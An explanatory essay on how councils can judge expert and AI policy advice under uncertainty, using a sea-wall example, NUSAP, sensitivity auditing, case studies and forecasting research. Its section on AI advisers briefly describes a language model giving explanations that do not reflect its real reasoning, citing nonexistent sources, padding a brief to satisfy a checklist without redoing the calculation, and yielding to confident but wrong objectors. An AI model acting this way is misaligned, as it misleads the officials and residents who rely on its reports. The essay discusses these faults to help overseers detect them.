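A margin of error usually measures only how much a result would vary if someone repeated the same method on similar data. A number can therefore have a narrow margin of error and still come from a poor method, such as one that measures the wrong thing.

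Suppose the council wants the average height of the year's highest tide at the sea wall, which varies from year to year with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 centimetres. If the adviser averages $n$ independent years of readings, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is 5 centimetres after 16 years and 2.5 centimetres after 64. But suppose the harbour shelters the gauge, so its readings are always 30 centimetres lower than the tide at the wall. After 64 years, the adviser could honestly report a standard error of 2.5 centimetres for an estimate that is about 30 centimetres too low. More years of data would reduce the standard error further but would not correct the gauge's 30-centimetre error.

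Something like this happened at Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site where the United States planned to bury nuclear waste. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes a safety model made of 286 smaller models. The modellers assumed that water would seep down through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found a form of chlorine from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the planned store, which implied a rate of around three metres a year, about 3,000 times the highest rate the modellers had assumed. They had treated the rock as uniform when it was full of cracks.

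Learning more can also widen the range of estimates. *When All Models Are Wrong*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the ranges in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's projections have grown as scientists included more processes. An overseer comparing two briefs should therefore find out what each adviser left out before preferring the one with the narrower range.

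PBL combines the two measures in a diagram that plots each input's pedigree against how much the input contributes to the uncertainty of the result. An input with a poor pedigree may be harmless if the result hardly depends on it. A large spread may be acceptable if the input is well founded, because the spread then reflects real variation. The council should first check the inputs that are both poorly founded and influential.

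### Auditing the whole brief

NUSAP assesses one number at a time. Sensitivity auditing covers the model that combines the numbers and the reasons for building it. It extends sensitivity analysis, which identifies the uncertain inputs that most change a model's output. Saltelli and colleagues think mathematical models can be used to confuse people. Their paper's title comes from a novel in which a young man complains that his priest is confusing him with Latin. The table applies their seven rules for sensitivity auditing to the sea-wall brief, using slightly shortened wording from Lo Piano and colleagues.

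| Rule | What an auditor might ask the adviser |
|---|---|
| Check for a rhetorical use of mathematics | Does the elaborate flood simulation change the ranking, or would a one-page calculation give the same one? |
| Hunt for assumptions | Does the brief assume that every homeowner will accept the buyout price? |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Did the adviser narrow the range for sea-level rise so that one option would clearly win? |
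| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | How low would the flood risk have to be for the wall to become the better choice? |
| Aim for transparency | Can an engineer hired by the residents rerun the calculation? |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | What happens to renters, whose losses don't appear in property values? |
| Analyse uncertainty and sensitivity thoroughly | Did the adviser vary all the uncertain inputs together? |

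A well-documented case supports the second rule. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands found a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. The government asked its public health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the link was causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country with about 110 cases a year. According to Saltelli and colleagues, De Jong and other researchers later analysed the calculation and identified 35 assumptions, some of which the institute's report had not stated.

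A workshop that included the institute's own experts then ranked the assumptions by their likely influence and scored their pedigrees. The assumptions ranked most influential had the weakest pedigrees. The most troublesome were in risk figures that the institute had taken from epidemiological studies, so an audit of the institute's own calculation would have missed them. The ranking relied on expert judgement, so it cannot prove which assumptions had the largest effect, but it supports the case for reviewers from several disciplines, because assumptions made in one field had affected a calculation in another.

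The third rule uses "garbage in, garbage out" as Funtowicz and Ravetz did, for work in which analysts suppress the uncertainty of the inputs because the outputs would otherwise be indeterminate. An honest brief might show that retreat could save the town £60 million or cost it £40 million. Clients rarely want to pay for that answer, so analysts face pressure to narrow the range of inputs until one option clearly wins. Saltelli and colleagues quote a test from the economist Edward Leamer, under which a conclusion is sturdy only if the analyst has tried a credibly wide range of assumptions and the resulting range of answers is still narrow enough to be useful.

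The last rule matters because analysts often change one input at a time, which can miss combinations of changes that would alter the decision. Suppose retreat is worth its cost only if it prevents more than £1.5 million of flood damage a year. With a 1% yearly chance of a flood that does £50 million of damage, the expected damage is £0.5 million a year. If either the chance is really 2% or the damage is really £100 million, the expected damage rises to £1 million a year, which doesn't change the decision. If both are true, it rises to £2 million a year and retreat is the better choice.

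This gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If we picture the full space of possibilities as a cube with the starting values at its centre, changing one input at a time never takes the analyst outside the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square. With ten, it fills about 0.25% of the cube, and most combinations in which several inputs are wrong together lie outside it.

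An audit may lead people to reject the model. Saltelli and colleagues mention an analysis of the costs of a large nuclear accident that contained 30 calculation steps and assumptions. Once stakeholders saw them, many judged the assumptions implausible or contentious and no longer considered the model relevant to policy. If the town's residents reacted this way, the council would no longer have a neat answer, but it would know what the residents were disputing.

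### When the author is a language model

NUSAP and sensitivity auditing were both developed for work by human authors, who can usually say where a number came from. A language model may produce a figure from patterns in its training data, with no source document to trace, or it may cite a document that does not exist. The safest rule is to score only what a person has found and read. Until someone finds the tide records behind the 1% estimate, its empirical basis should score 0, even though the figure may be right.

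A real source can also mislead. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how language models gather data with how people build scientific knowledge. It draws on a 2014 study in which scientists explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper about gravitational waves. If specialists' reasons for ignoring a paper are never published, a model that has only read the literature may treat the paper as sound. A reviewer who checks only that the paper exists would then score it too highly.

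The adviser's stated reasons are another weak point. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its recommendation, so the explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation. In Gürdal and Torul's tests, the models' votes and written reasons leaned in opposite directions. People rationalise too, but unlike a person, a model can be rerun. If the brief recommends retreat because of the flood risk, the overseer can halve the stated risk and ask again in a new session. If the recommendation stays the same whatever the risk, it probably does not depend on that risk.

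A model can also rewrite its brief to suit the checklist. If the prompt includes the seven rules, the model can add a paragraph on hidden assumptions, a section on renters and a table of plausible pedigree scores without changing the calculation. A human consultant could do the same, but it would take days instead of seconds. These additions may be useful as a list of things to check, but they are poor evidence that anyone has checked them. More convincing evidence comes from outside the text, such as an engineer who reruns the calculation with other inputs or an official who calls the harbour office about the gauge.

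Responsibility is harder to replace. Funtowicz and Ravetz observe that a professional consultant is responsible for the outcome, and that a serious error can end the consultant's career. An AI adviser has no career to lose, so reviewers assessing the "people" part of quality have to look at the official who signs the brief and the company that supplies the model.

Lo Piano and colleagues recommend exploring many of the paths an analysis could have taken, because different teams can reach different results from the same data. Few councils could pay fifty teams of consultants, but an AI adviser could cheaply repeat the sea-wall analysis under hundreds of combinations of assumptions. This would cover only the assumptions that somebody had thought to vary, so the residents would still need to look for others.

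Recent post-normal writing about AI has dealt more with governing the technology than with judging its advice. In 2025 the legal scholar Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, argued that the European Union's AI Act contradicts itself. It treats AI as dynamic and unpredictable, but relies on risk categories, conformity assessments and industry-led technical standards, which only make sense if regulators can know and control the systems. Amodio warns that companies could use the standards to turn their own priorities into requirements that seem objective, and prefers the participatory assessments that UNESCO promotes.

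Part of this argument carries over to AI advice. Amodio points out that even someone who perfectly understood an algorithm's design would not know all its effects once people used it in a particular setting. The council therefore cannot rely on a certificate for the model to judge whether this brief about this beach is any good. Amodio also notes that the companies that dominate AI tend to keep their knowledge proprietary, so the transparency rule is hard to satisfy. This problem is older than language models. Lo Piano and colleagues complain about a proprietary model of childhood obesity policies in Europe that outsiders could not inspect.

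### Is post-normal science too vague, too relativist or too easy to exploit?

Post-normal science has been accused of vagueness, starting with its name. Funtowicz published a short online guide to the subject, and David Wojick, who studies reasoning in policy disputes, replied that "post-normal" sounds like a claim to replace normal science. He also could not tell whether the term covered only the science within a policy issue or the whole issue. Funtowicz answered that post-normal science is not meant to become a new normal, and that he did not favour eliminating the ambiguity in the word "science". The field still has no single doctrine. *Editorial reflections on post normal science and ethics* (2025) introduces ten papers on the subject as "plural reflections".

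Wojick has a point about the boundaries. The diagram has no units on either axis and no threshold for "high", so a ministry and its critics could put the same question in different zones. This matters if the zone determines who may take part in the review, but much less for using the tools, because anyone can score a number's pedigree or look for hidden assumptions without first deciding whether the question is post-normal.

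The sociologist Peter Weingart objected in 1997 that post-normal science repeated an older debate and offered no new theory of knowledge. Funtowicz himself describes it as a development of "trans-science", the physicist Alvin Weinberg's 1972 term for questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. The objection may be correct as history, but people can still use a checklist to find mistakes even if the philosophy behind it is not new.

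A more serious charge is relativism, since if quality replaces truth and every perspective is legitimate, a resident's hunch might seem to count as much as a tide record. Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that they do not dispute the expertise of qualified scientists in their accepted fields, but question the quality of that work when it is applied to a policy problem with environmental, social and ethical sides. On this interpretation, the fisherman can challenge the choice of gauge, but residents cannot change its measurements by voting.

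However, they write that facts and values "cannot be realistically separated" in such problems, and they accept anecdotes and informal surveys as "extended facts". They give no rule for weighing an anecdote against a measurement. The pedigree matrix can partly fill this gap if reviewers apply it to everyone's claims, though it cannot settle disputes about values. A family story that the sea reached the church in 1953 would score poorly on method but might score well as a proxy, because it concerns the town itself. A water mark on the church wall would raise its validation score.

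The third worry is that a wider review lets in people who want to obstruct it. Funtowicz and Ravetz admit that some participants treat scientists as "hired guns" and that others will not listen to any evidence against their case. They reply that ordinary science has always had such people, and that experts also have biases they may not notice. Closing the review would therefore not remove bias, but an open review would still need a way to control it. Ethicists discussing AI, for example, have found themselves isolated in a room dominated by industry representatives. Funtowicz and Ravetz leave the maintenance of quality as a major task for the future.

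The tools can help an obstructive group. Saltelli and colleagues describe how tobacco companies amplified doubts about the harm from smoking, and how industry did the same when American regulators wanted stricter limits on beryllium, a toxic metal. A list of 35 questionable assumptions would be very useful to such a campaign. Wojick adds that supporters and opponents of a policy will argue about the degree of uncertainty, as they do about everything else.

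Sensitivity auditing has a partial answer, because its third rule covers exaggerated uncertainty as well as hidden uncertainty. An overseer can require objectors to meet the same standard as the adviser and ask whether an objection would change the recommendation. Suppose a developer who wants the wall disputes the price of demolishing the empty houses. If retreat remains the better option at three times that price, the council can note the objection and carry on. A determined objector will then attack the council's model, and this test protects the council from delay only as far as that model is sound.

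## What happens when people outside the expert circle review the advice?

Most of the evidence on whether an extended peer community improves advice comes from case studies. Scholars tend to choose cases where something striking happened, so these studies can show how outsiders help or fail, but not how often.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. Officials first told the public there was no risk. On 20 June, the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria (north-west England) and north Wales. The ministry expected the ban to last three weeks.

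Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains the reasoning. Lamb samples had contained 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, and the legal limit was 1,000. A lamb excretes half of its caesium about every 12 days. If it took in no more, three weeks would bring it down to

$$1500 \times 0.5^{21/12} \approx 450.$$

The arithmetic is right, but the lambs did take in more caesium. The scientists had used a model developed for lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that grass cannot absorb it. Upland soils are acid and peaty, so the caesium there stayed available to plant roots and the lambs kept eating it. In July the ministry extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions affected about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, a fifth of the national flock.

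The sociologist Wynne (1992), who interviewed Cumbrian farmers, reports in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that scientists discovered the soil error over the next two years, when they investigated why contamination had stayed high. In this account, the correction did not come from farmers who knew their soil.

The farmers did catch a flaw in an experiment. Scientists wanted to know whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce contamination, so they spread different amounts on different plots and fenced sheep into each. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the results. The scientists ignored them, and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Officials were also advising farmers to keep their lambs back until caesium levels fell, but the farmers knew they did not have enough valley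 grass to do so.

The Country Landowners Association warned that the restrictions might last 30 years. In February 1988 the junior minister Baroness Trumpington replied that there was "no evidence" for this, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament. The last restrictions ended after 26 years.

Relations improved slowly, and mostly at the local level. Farmers helped the teams that measured their sheep and discussed the readings with them. They came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute who were open about what they did not know, but they never stopped distrusting the central ministry.

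### AIDS activists and drug trials

American AIDS activists had more effect, partly because researchers needed patients to cooperate. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, describes how people without scientific training came to influence AIDS drug trials in the late 1980s. Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they often excluded patients who had taken other medicines or whose test results fell outside a set range. Terry Sutton, an activist with an eye infection that threatened his sight, could not join a trial of one drug because he had already taken another.

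The activists thought this was unfair and also bad science. Some patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines once they were in, so the strict rules produced data that only looked clean. Patients were well placed to know about this because some of them were doing it. The activists added that results from a narrow group, mostly middle-class white men, might not hold for everyone who later took the drug.

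Some specialists had already seen the problem. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups of patients, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the mess of ordinary medical practice. The activists took the pragmatic side of this existing argument and added their knowledge of how patients behaved and a good deal of pressure. More than 1,000 people joined each of two demonstrations, at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 and the National Institutes of Health in 1990.

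The activists also studied the science. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film at Harvard, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. Richman later considered Harrington an important contributor.

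Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients and to let them take other medicines during a trial. Activists won full voting rights on the committees that oversee AIDS drug development at the National Institutes of Health. The outsiders changed the research, and there is good reason to think they improved it. But Epstein does not compare the reformed trials with the old ones, and nobody has measured the improvement. Some of the leading activists later moved back towards the fastidious view, because hopes of a quick cure had faded and they wanted firmer data about the drugs they had.

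### A Dutch statistician goes to the newspapers

In the Netherlands, the criticism began with Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a senior statistician at RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment. For years he had told his superiors that its environmental branch relied too heavily on computer models and made too few measurements. On 20 January 1999 he made the complaint in the newspaper *Trouw*, which declared in a front-page headline that the institute "Lies and Deceives". He charged that RIVM's yearly report on the environment gave figures with more precision than anyone could justify, because many came from models that nobody had checked rigorously against observations.

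*Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science* (Petersen, 2006) recounts that RIVM then suspended de Kwaadsteniet, but also promised to publish information on the uncertainties in later editions of the report. RIVM's environment director replied that measurements alone cannot link pollution to its sources, and that politicians must often decide before the science is complete. This is a good defence of using models, but it does not justify reporting their results too precisely. On that point he said only that the summaries for policymakers took the relevant uncertainties into account.

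Parliament took up the matter within days. The environment minister, Jan Pronk, defended RIVM's integrity and gave it more money for monitoring. In return, RIVM had to arrange more regular outside reviews and report uncertainty more clearly. The lower house debated RIVM's figures further after a committee meeting on 11 February (Tweede Kamer, 1999).

The environmental branch, which later became the agency PBL, then worked with Utrecht University and an international team on the guidance that recommends NUSAP. Its authors included Ravetz. The guidance divides an assessment into six parts:

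1. framing the problem
2. involving stakeholders
3. choosing indicators
4. appraising the available knowledge
5. mapping the uncertainties
6. reporting them

Analysts usually concentrate on the last two, but the first four also affect how much uncertainty a reader sees. For instance, the choice of indicators can leave out renters' losses before anyone calculates a margin of error. *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions* (van der Sluijs et al., 2008) describes the aim as advice that is relevant, scientifically tenable and "robust under societal scrutiny".

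The agency also opened its reports to more people. *Example from practice* describes workshops in which scientists, students, policymakers, industry representatives and campaigners assessed how one of its regular reports communicated uncertainty. Hage and Leroy's *Stakeholder Participation Guidance for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency* advises project leaders on choosing participants and methods.

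Petersen observed that the agency's analysts became more reflective about their choice of models and that its reports paid more attention to uncertainty. He worked there and helped write the guidance, so he was well informed but hardly neutral. The case is also weaker evidence than the other two that lay knowledge helps, because an expert found the fault. The newspaper and Parliament made the institute respond to a complaint its managers had resisted for years.

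### Published comments at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, routinely responds to critics. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register to comment on its drafts, and governments comment too. The authors must address the comments, and separate review editors check that they have. After finishing a report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change drew 78,007 comments.

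Publishing reviewers' questions and the authors' replies gives readers a better chance of finding judgements that the report itself may not reveal. The IPCC concluded in 2001 that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Petersen points out that this conclusion depended partly on the authors' judgement of how good the climate models were. They had no agreed vocabulary for separating that judgement from statistical error, so outsiders could see little of its influence.

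Requiring authors to reply to reviewers doesn't guarantee a good reply. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Reviewers had questioned the passage in draft, but the authors kept the date, and the IPCC acknowledged the mistake only in 2010. The published comments at least let outsiders establish that the mistake came from carelessness with a warning rather than bad luck.

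### Reviews that stalled or served an interest

The sheep restrictions also show how wider review may have done more harm than good. In 1997 scientists from the National Radiological Protection Board, a public body, asked farmers, their unions, conservation bodies and officials about alternatives to testing every sheep before sale. The options included improving the upland pasture and dosing sheep with Prussian blue, a compound that reduces the amount of caesium they absorb. The participants rejected many of the alternatives because they would damage sensitive land, harm lamb's natural image or cost too much. The restrictions stayed in place for another 15 years.

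Nisbet, who worked on that review, thinks the process worked well because it considered the environment and farmers' livelihoods as well as radiation. However, every option accepted the limit of 1,000 becquerels, which officials had kept "without question" since 1986. It was specialists who reopened the question of the limit. In 2007 and 2009 the International Commission on Radiological Protection advised governments to consider the dose people actually receive. The UK's Food Standards Agency then estimated that, without restrictions, the more highly exposed consumers would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, well under the reference level of 1. It judged the restrictions out of proportion to the risk and ended the last of them on 1 June 2012, after a 12-week public consultation.

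The review may have kept the restrictions in place for an extra 15 years, but it isn't certain that the government could have lifted them in 1997. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so radioactive decay alone implies that the highest dose would have been about 40% greater in 1997, or 0.29 millisieverts. The true figure was probably higher, since caesium also becomes less available to plants over time. British shoppers were also worried about "mad cow disease", and lifting the restrictions might have frightened them away from lamb. Still, the case shows that a broad group can examine the options carefully without questioning the most important assumption.

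In other cases outsiders win by pressure. Funtowicz and Ravetz used Lyme disease as an example of local people noticing what doctors had missed, but Epstein describes a less encouraging episode, in which the organisers of a 1992 conference on the disease rejected several presentations, then reinstated them at the last minute because patients' groups demanded it. One member of the programme committee complained that nobody had consulted him. The rejected work may have been good, but the amount of support for it didn't show whether it was.

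Companies can also use a right to challenge evidence for their own purposes. The Data Quality Act, an American law, resembles extended peer review in that it lets people ask federal agencies to correct information they publish. In *Post-normal institutional identities*, Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli (2017) cite the disputes over it as a case in which industry amplified uncertainty to keep regulators from tightening standards. They also observe that the European Commission's consultations reach very few citizens. Open consultations favour organisations that can pay someone to write comments.

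### Who may review?

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, agree that governments should listen to more people than certified scientists. They call the question of where this should stop the "Problem of Extension", and answer that a reviewer of technical claims needs specialist experience. The Cumbrian farmers had it, so Collins and Evans call people like them "experience-based experts" who lack certificates. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction. In their view, such experts belong to small specialist groups rather than the population as a whole. They also separate expertise from political rights, so every citizen could vote on whether to build a nuclear power station without being qualified to judge how caesium behaves in peat.

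*Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical book review in Times Higher Education, offers some support for drawing the line there. It discusses local studies that seem to have taken Wynne's as their model. The people interviewed lived near the problem in question, but they had great difficulty understanding the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information.

The other side objects that this rule applies only after somebody has decided the question is technical. Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli give the example of genetically modified crops. Supporters complained that the hostile public was ignoring the evidence on health, but an EU-funded study found that food safety was not prominent among citizens' concerns. People asked why anyone needed the crops, who would benefit and who had decided to develop them. Nobody needs specialist experience to ask those questions, and a panel of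 toxicologists and farmers could settle the safety question without addressing them. Funtowicz therefore wants the problem defined and the solutions evaluated according to the affected communities' own criteria.

*The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies* takes a third position, defining experts by their role in connecting a body of knowledge with a decision. It argues that both official and lay experts have to win recognition. This describes how people come to be treated as experts, but a council choosing reviewers also needs to know whose claims deserve recognition.

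Much of the disagreement disappears if the council considers each claim in its advice separately. Collins and Evans have the better rule for the cost of the wall or the height of the tide, where a reviewer who knows nothing about either will mostly add noise. Their opponents have the better rule for deciding how much the town owes its future residents and which options to consider. Some choices are harder to sort. Wynne reports that scientists described contamination over areas so large that the descriptions hid differences between farms in the same valley. The size of an area on a map can affect which families are able to sell their lambs, even though it looks like a technical matter.

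Neither rule determines who may speak for a group. The leading AIDS activists were mostly white, well-educated, middle-class men. One activist told Epstein that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. Learning the language of medical research made the leaders effective reviewers, but it also distanced them from the rest of the movement and made them less typical of the patients they spoke for. A council may therefore need some reviewers who have learned the technical language and others who have not.

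### Reviewing an AI adviser

Outsiders in these cases were most useful when they knew something the specialists did not, could see how the specialists had reached their conclusions, could make somebody respond, and had enough time. These few cases cannot prove that all four conditions are necessary, but they show what goes wrong without them. An AI adviser makes some of these conditions easier to meet and others harder.

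Outsiders' own knowledge should remain valuable. A language model has taken in far more text than any official could read, but Nisbet points out that hill farmers pass on their expertise by word of mouth and apprenticeship rather than in writing, so the model will have missed most of it. The fisherman who knows that the tide gauge sits in a sheltered harbour is as useful to a council with an AI adviser as to one with a human consultant, and perhaps more useful if the AI has no first-hand information about the beach.

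Outside reviewers could have much better access to an AI adviser. In one evening, Cumbrian farmers could have asked it what it assumed about the soil and had it repeat the forecast for ground that does not bind caesium. But they would first have had to suspect the soil, and they did not. A more general question might have helped, such as what would have to be true for the three-week forecast to fail. Reviewers would also need the same model version, instructions and documents that the council used, because a different setup might have given different advice.

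A model's ability to answer every comment is a poor substitute for a duty to respond. The model could quickly draft a polite, specific reply to each of 78,007 comments without anyone considering whether the advice should change. It might also give in to a confident objector who is wrong. A reply is more useful when an official with the power to change the advice must accept or reject the objection and sign the decision. De Kwaadsteniet argued with his superiors for years. RIVM promised to publish information on uncertainty after he went to a newspaper, and agreed to more regular outside reviews after Parliament took up the matter.

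According to Wynne, the scientists who had misjudged the caesium did not admit to a serious mistake, and RIVM suspended the employee who criticised it. An AI adviser has no career or reputation to defend and cannot suspend anybody, so reviewers may find it easier to obtain a correction. But it also loses nothing by being wrong, and reviewers have less basis for deciding whether to trust it. The Cumbrian farmers judged scientists by their past conduct and learned to tell the candid ones from the rest. Judging a model this way requires somebody to keep a record of its advice, and its developer may replace the model before the record is long enough to be useful.

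Time is the hardest condition to meet. A 60,000-word report takes about four hours to read at 250 words a minute. If an AI adviser issued a revised version every night of a 12-week consultation, a resident who read all 84 versions would spend about 336 hours reading. Objections to Monday's version might no longer apply by Tuesday. The food regulator's 12-week consultation on ending the sheep restrictions concerned a single proposal and drew 15 responses.

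The council could avoid this by keeping one version unchanged during review, limiting its length, and listing every change before asking for comments again. It would lose some of the speed that made the AI adviser attractive, but only for the version it intends to act on.

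## What have governments learned about judging human advisers?

Once a council has settled on the version of a brief to review, the reviewers need standards for judging it. Policy analysts, who study the options for public decisions, have argued about such standards for decades. They seldom learn whether their advice was right, so they have had to find other ways to tell good work from bad.

### Advice as an argument

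The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1980), in *The Craft of Applied Systems Analysis*, traced the problem to the field's origins in the Second World War. Natural scientists advised commanders on repeated operations, so they could check a theory against the next few. Their successors moved on to questions such as nuclear strategy, where direct checks were often impossible and the old standards no longer fitted.

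Majone concluded that people should judge an analysis by how the analysts did it. Procedure matters much more when people have no agreed test for the result, which is why courts and legislatures take such care over their procedures. A car buyer, by contrast, can ignore how the manufacturer organises its factory, because the buyer can judge the car itself.

On this view a policy study is an argument rather than a proof, and a reviewer can question it at several points. In the sea-wall brief, sixty years of tide readings are data. The adviser turns them into information by fitting a curve and using it to estimate a 1% chance of a flood each year. That figure becomes evidence when the adviser uses it to persuade the council to move people's homes. Even if the readings are accurate and the curve fits well, the 1% figure could still be weak evidence for moving the homes.

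Majone thought minimum standards could come from studying "pitfalls", errors serious enough to ruin a study's conclusion. Analysts may settle on an answer before they start, or begin calculating before they understand the problem. Some learn a new technique and then look for a problem to use it on. Others write as if one person will decide, when the policy has to get past ministers, officials and the public.

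He also regarded two common calculations as ways of arguing with a sceptic. A break-even analysis finds the point at which two options are equally good. An *a fortiori* analysis gives the rival option every advantage and checks whether it still loses. If retreat beats the wall even at half the engineers' estimate of the wall's cost, nobody needs to argue over whether that estimate is 10% too high.

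Good practice doesn't guarantee a right answer. Majone accepted that a few different judgements at crucial points could lead to radically different conclusions. He also wrote that most of a craft's standards are unwritten and learned from example, so an outsider may struggle to apply them.

### Small steps and watchdogs

The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, doubted that anyone could analyse a complex problem completely. To be thorough, he wrote, an official setting policy on inflation would have to list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. The official would then have to compare every possible policy, including abolishing all prices and markets.

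A real official would probably aim to keep prices level, bear one or two other goals in mind, and compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one. After seeing the results, the official would adjust the policy and try again. Lindblom defended this method, which he called "successive limited comparisons".

Lindblom's approach offers two partial substitutes for a ground truth. The first is taking small steps, which can expose a mistake while people can still correct it. The second is agreement on a policy, which he considered the usual practical test of a good one. People can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. In the coastal town, conservationists might support restoring the dunes for the birds, and a taxpayers' group might support it because it is cheap.

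Each analyst will overlook something, so Lindblom relied on other people to notice it. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, he argued that every important interest has a "watchdog", and that policy improves as these watchdogs respond to one another. He called this "partisan mutual adjustment".

The sea wall is a hard case for this approach. Future residents have no watchdog of their own, and renters may have a weak one. Building half the wall would not prevent half the flooding, and the council cannot easily rebuild a street it has demolished. Small steps can also lead to an outcome nobody chose. If the council raises the wall by 20 centimetres every decade, people may keep building behind it until retreat becomes unaffordable.

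### Brokers and advocates

Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles an expert can play. A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions, such as how high the tide will be. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option. An honest broker clarifies or widens the choice.

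Suppose the council receives two versions of the sea-wall brief. The first, written by an honest broker, covers five options: a higher wall, immediate retreat, retreat in stages, restored dunes, and houses on stilts. For each option, it gives the cost, who would pay, and the assumptions that would make it the best choice. It also shows how the results change with the discount rate and leaves the choice of rate to the council.

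In the second version, the adviser compares only the wall and immediate retreat, and recommends retreat. The adviser explains that they used a 1% discount rate because future residents should count almost as much as present ones. This is issue advocacy, and Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy.

If the adviser deletes that explanation, keeps the 1% rate in the calculations, and writes that the analysis shows retreat is cheaper, the adviser becomes what Pielke calls a stealth issue advocate, someone who hides advocacy behind a claim to be reporting science. Pielke (2007) warned that issue advocacy, often in this form, was threatening the other roles, especially the honest broker's.

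One person probably can't be a fully honest broker. Pielke thinks committees do it better, because individuals have biases and rarely know everything relevant. Lindblom went further and held that all analysis serves some constituency, according to 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans*. He wanted "thoughtful" partisans who recognise whose interests they serve but still help solve the shared problem. The first brief supports his point, because somebody chose those five options and left out a sixth. But it leaves the council far more to decide than the second does, so the distinction is useful as a matter of degree.

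### Scoring experts' forecasts

These accounts describe what good advisers should do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how well experts do the part of their work that can be checked against events, their forecasts. He had no "control groups in history", as he put it in a talk summarized by the Long Now Foundation (2007). Between 1984 and 2003 he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 officials, professors, journalists and other experts. One question was whether Mikhail Gorbachev would lose power in a coup.

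Jason Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* how Tetlock scored experts' forecasts. For each question, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely they seemed. Tetlock then measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration compares the stated probabilities with how often the events happened, while discrimination measures whether forecasters gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. Both scores are necessary because someone who always gave each outcome a one-third chance would be perfectly calibrated, since one of the three always happens, but would tell a government nothing.

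The experts Tetlock studied did only slightly better than random guessing and worse than a statistical model, according to PanAm Post's *Why experts almost always get it wrong* (2019). Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the main finding was that experts were "pretty seriously overconfident". Steve LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment* reports that open-minded, self-critical experts, whom Tetlock called "foxes", consistently beat "hedgehogs", who applied one doctrine rigidly and predicted too much change. Tetlock's later work for the American intelligence community suggested that organisations can identify good forecasters and train them.

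A government therefore has good reason to judge advisers by their past forecasts rather than their reputations. But a forecasting record covers only questions whose answers later became known. An adviser could forecast floods very well and still have no special insight into how much the town owes its renters.

### One dataset, 73 teams

Another way to test experts is to give them all the same task and see whether they agree. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams received the same survey data from 31 countries, along with figures on immigration. The researchers had little reason to chase a striking result, because everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found.

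The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models that produced numerical results. Just over half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 16.9% showed that it increased support. Sixteen teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which brought the total to 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it.

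Breznau and colleagues then looked for the source of the differences. They recorded the teams' free choices, which are those the evidence and instructions leave open, such as which countries to include. They also measured the researchers' expertise and attitudes to immigration. Together, these factors left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. With so few teams and so many possible combinations of choices, a statistical model could easily miss how the choices worked together, so the unexplained variation isn't necessarily random.

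A council that commissions one study sees the result of one team's analytical choices. The study's margin of error doesn't include how much another competent team's answer might differ.

Engzell (2023) objected in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams had tested several hypotheses, not one. The data included two main measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, covering subjects from jobs to housing. Immigration could affect these differently, so some of the spread may reflect different questions instead of unreliable answers. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's objection weakens the case for distrusting social science in general, but it is less reassuring for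 a council because a council's questions are often at least as vague.

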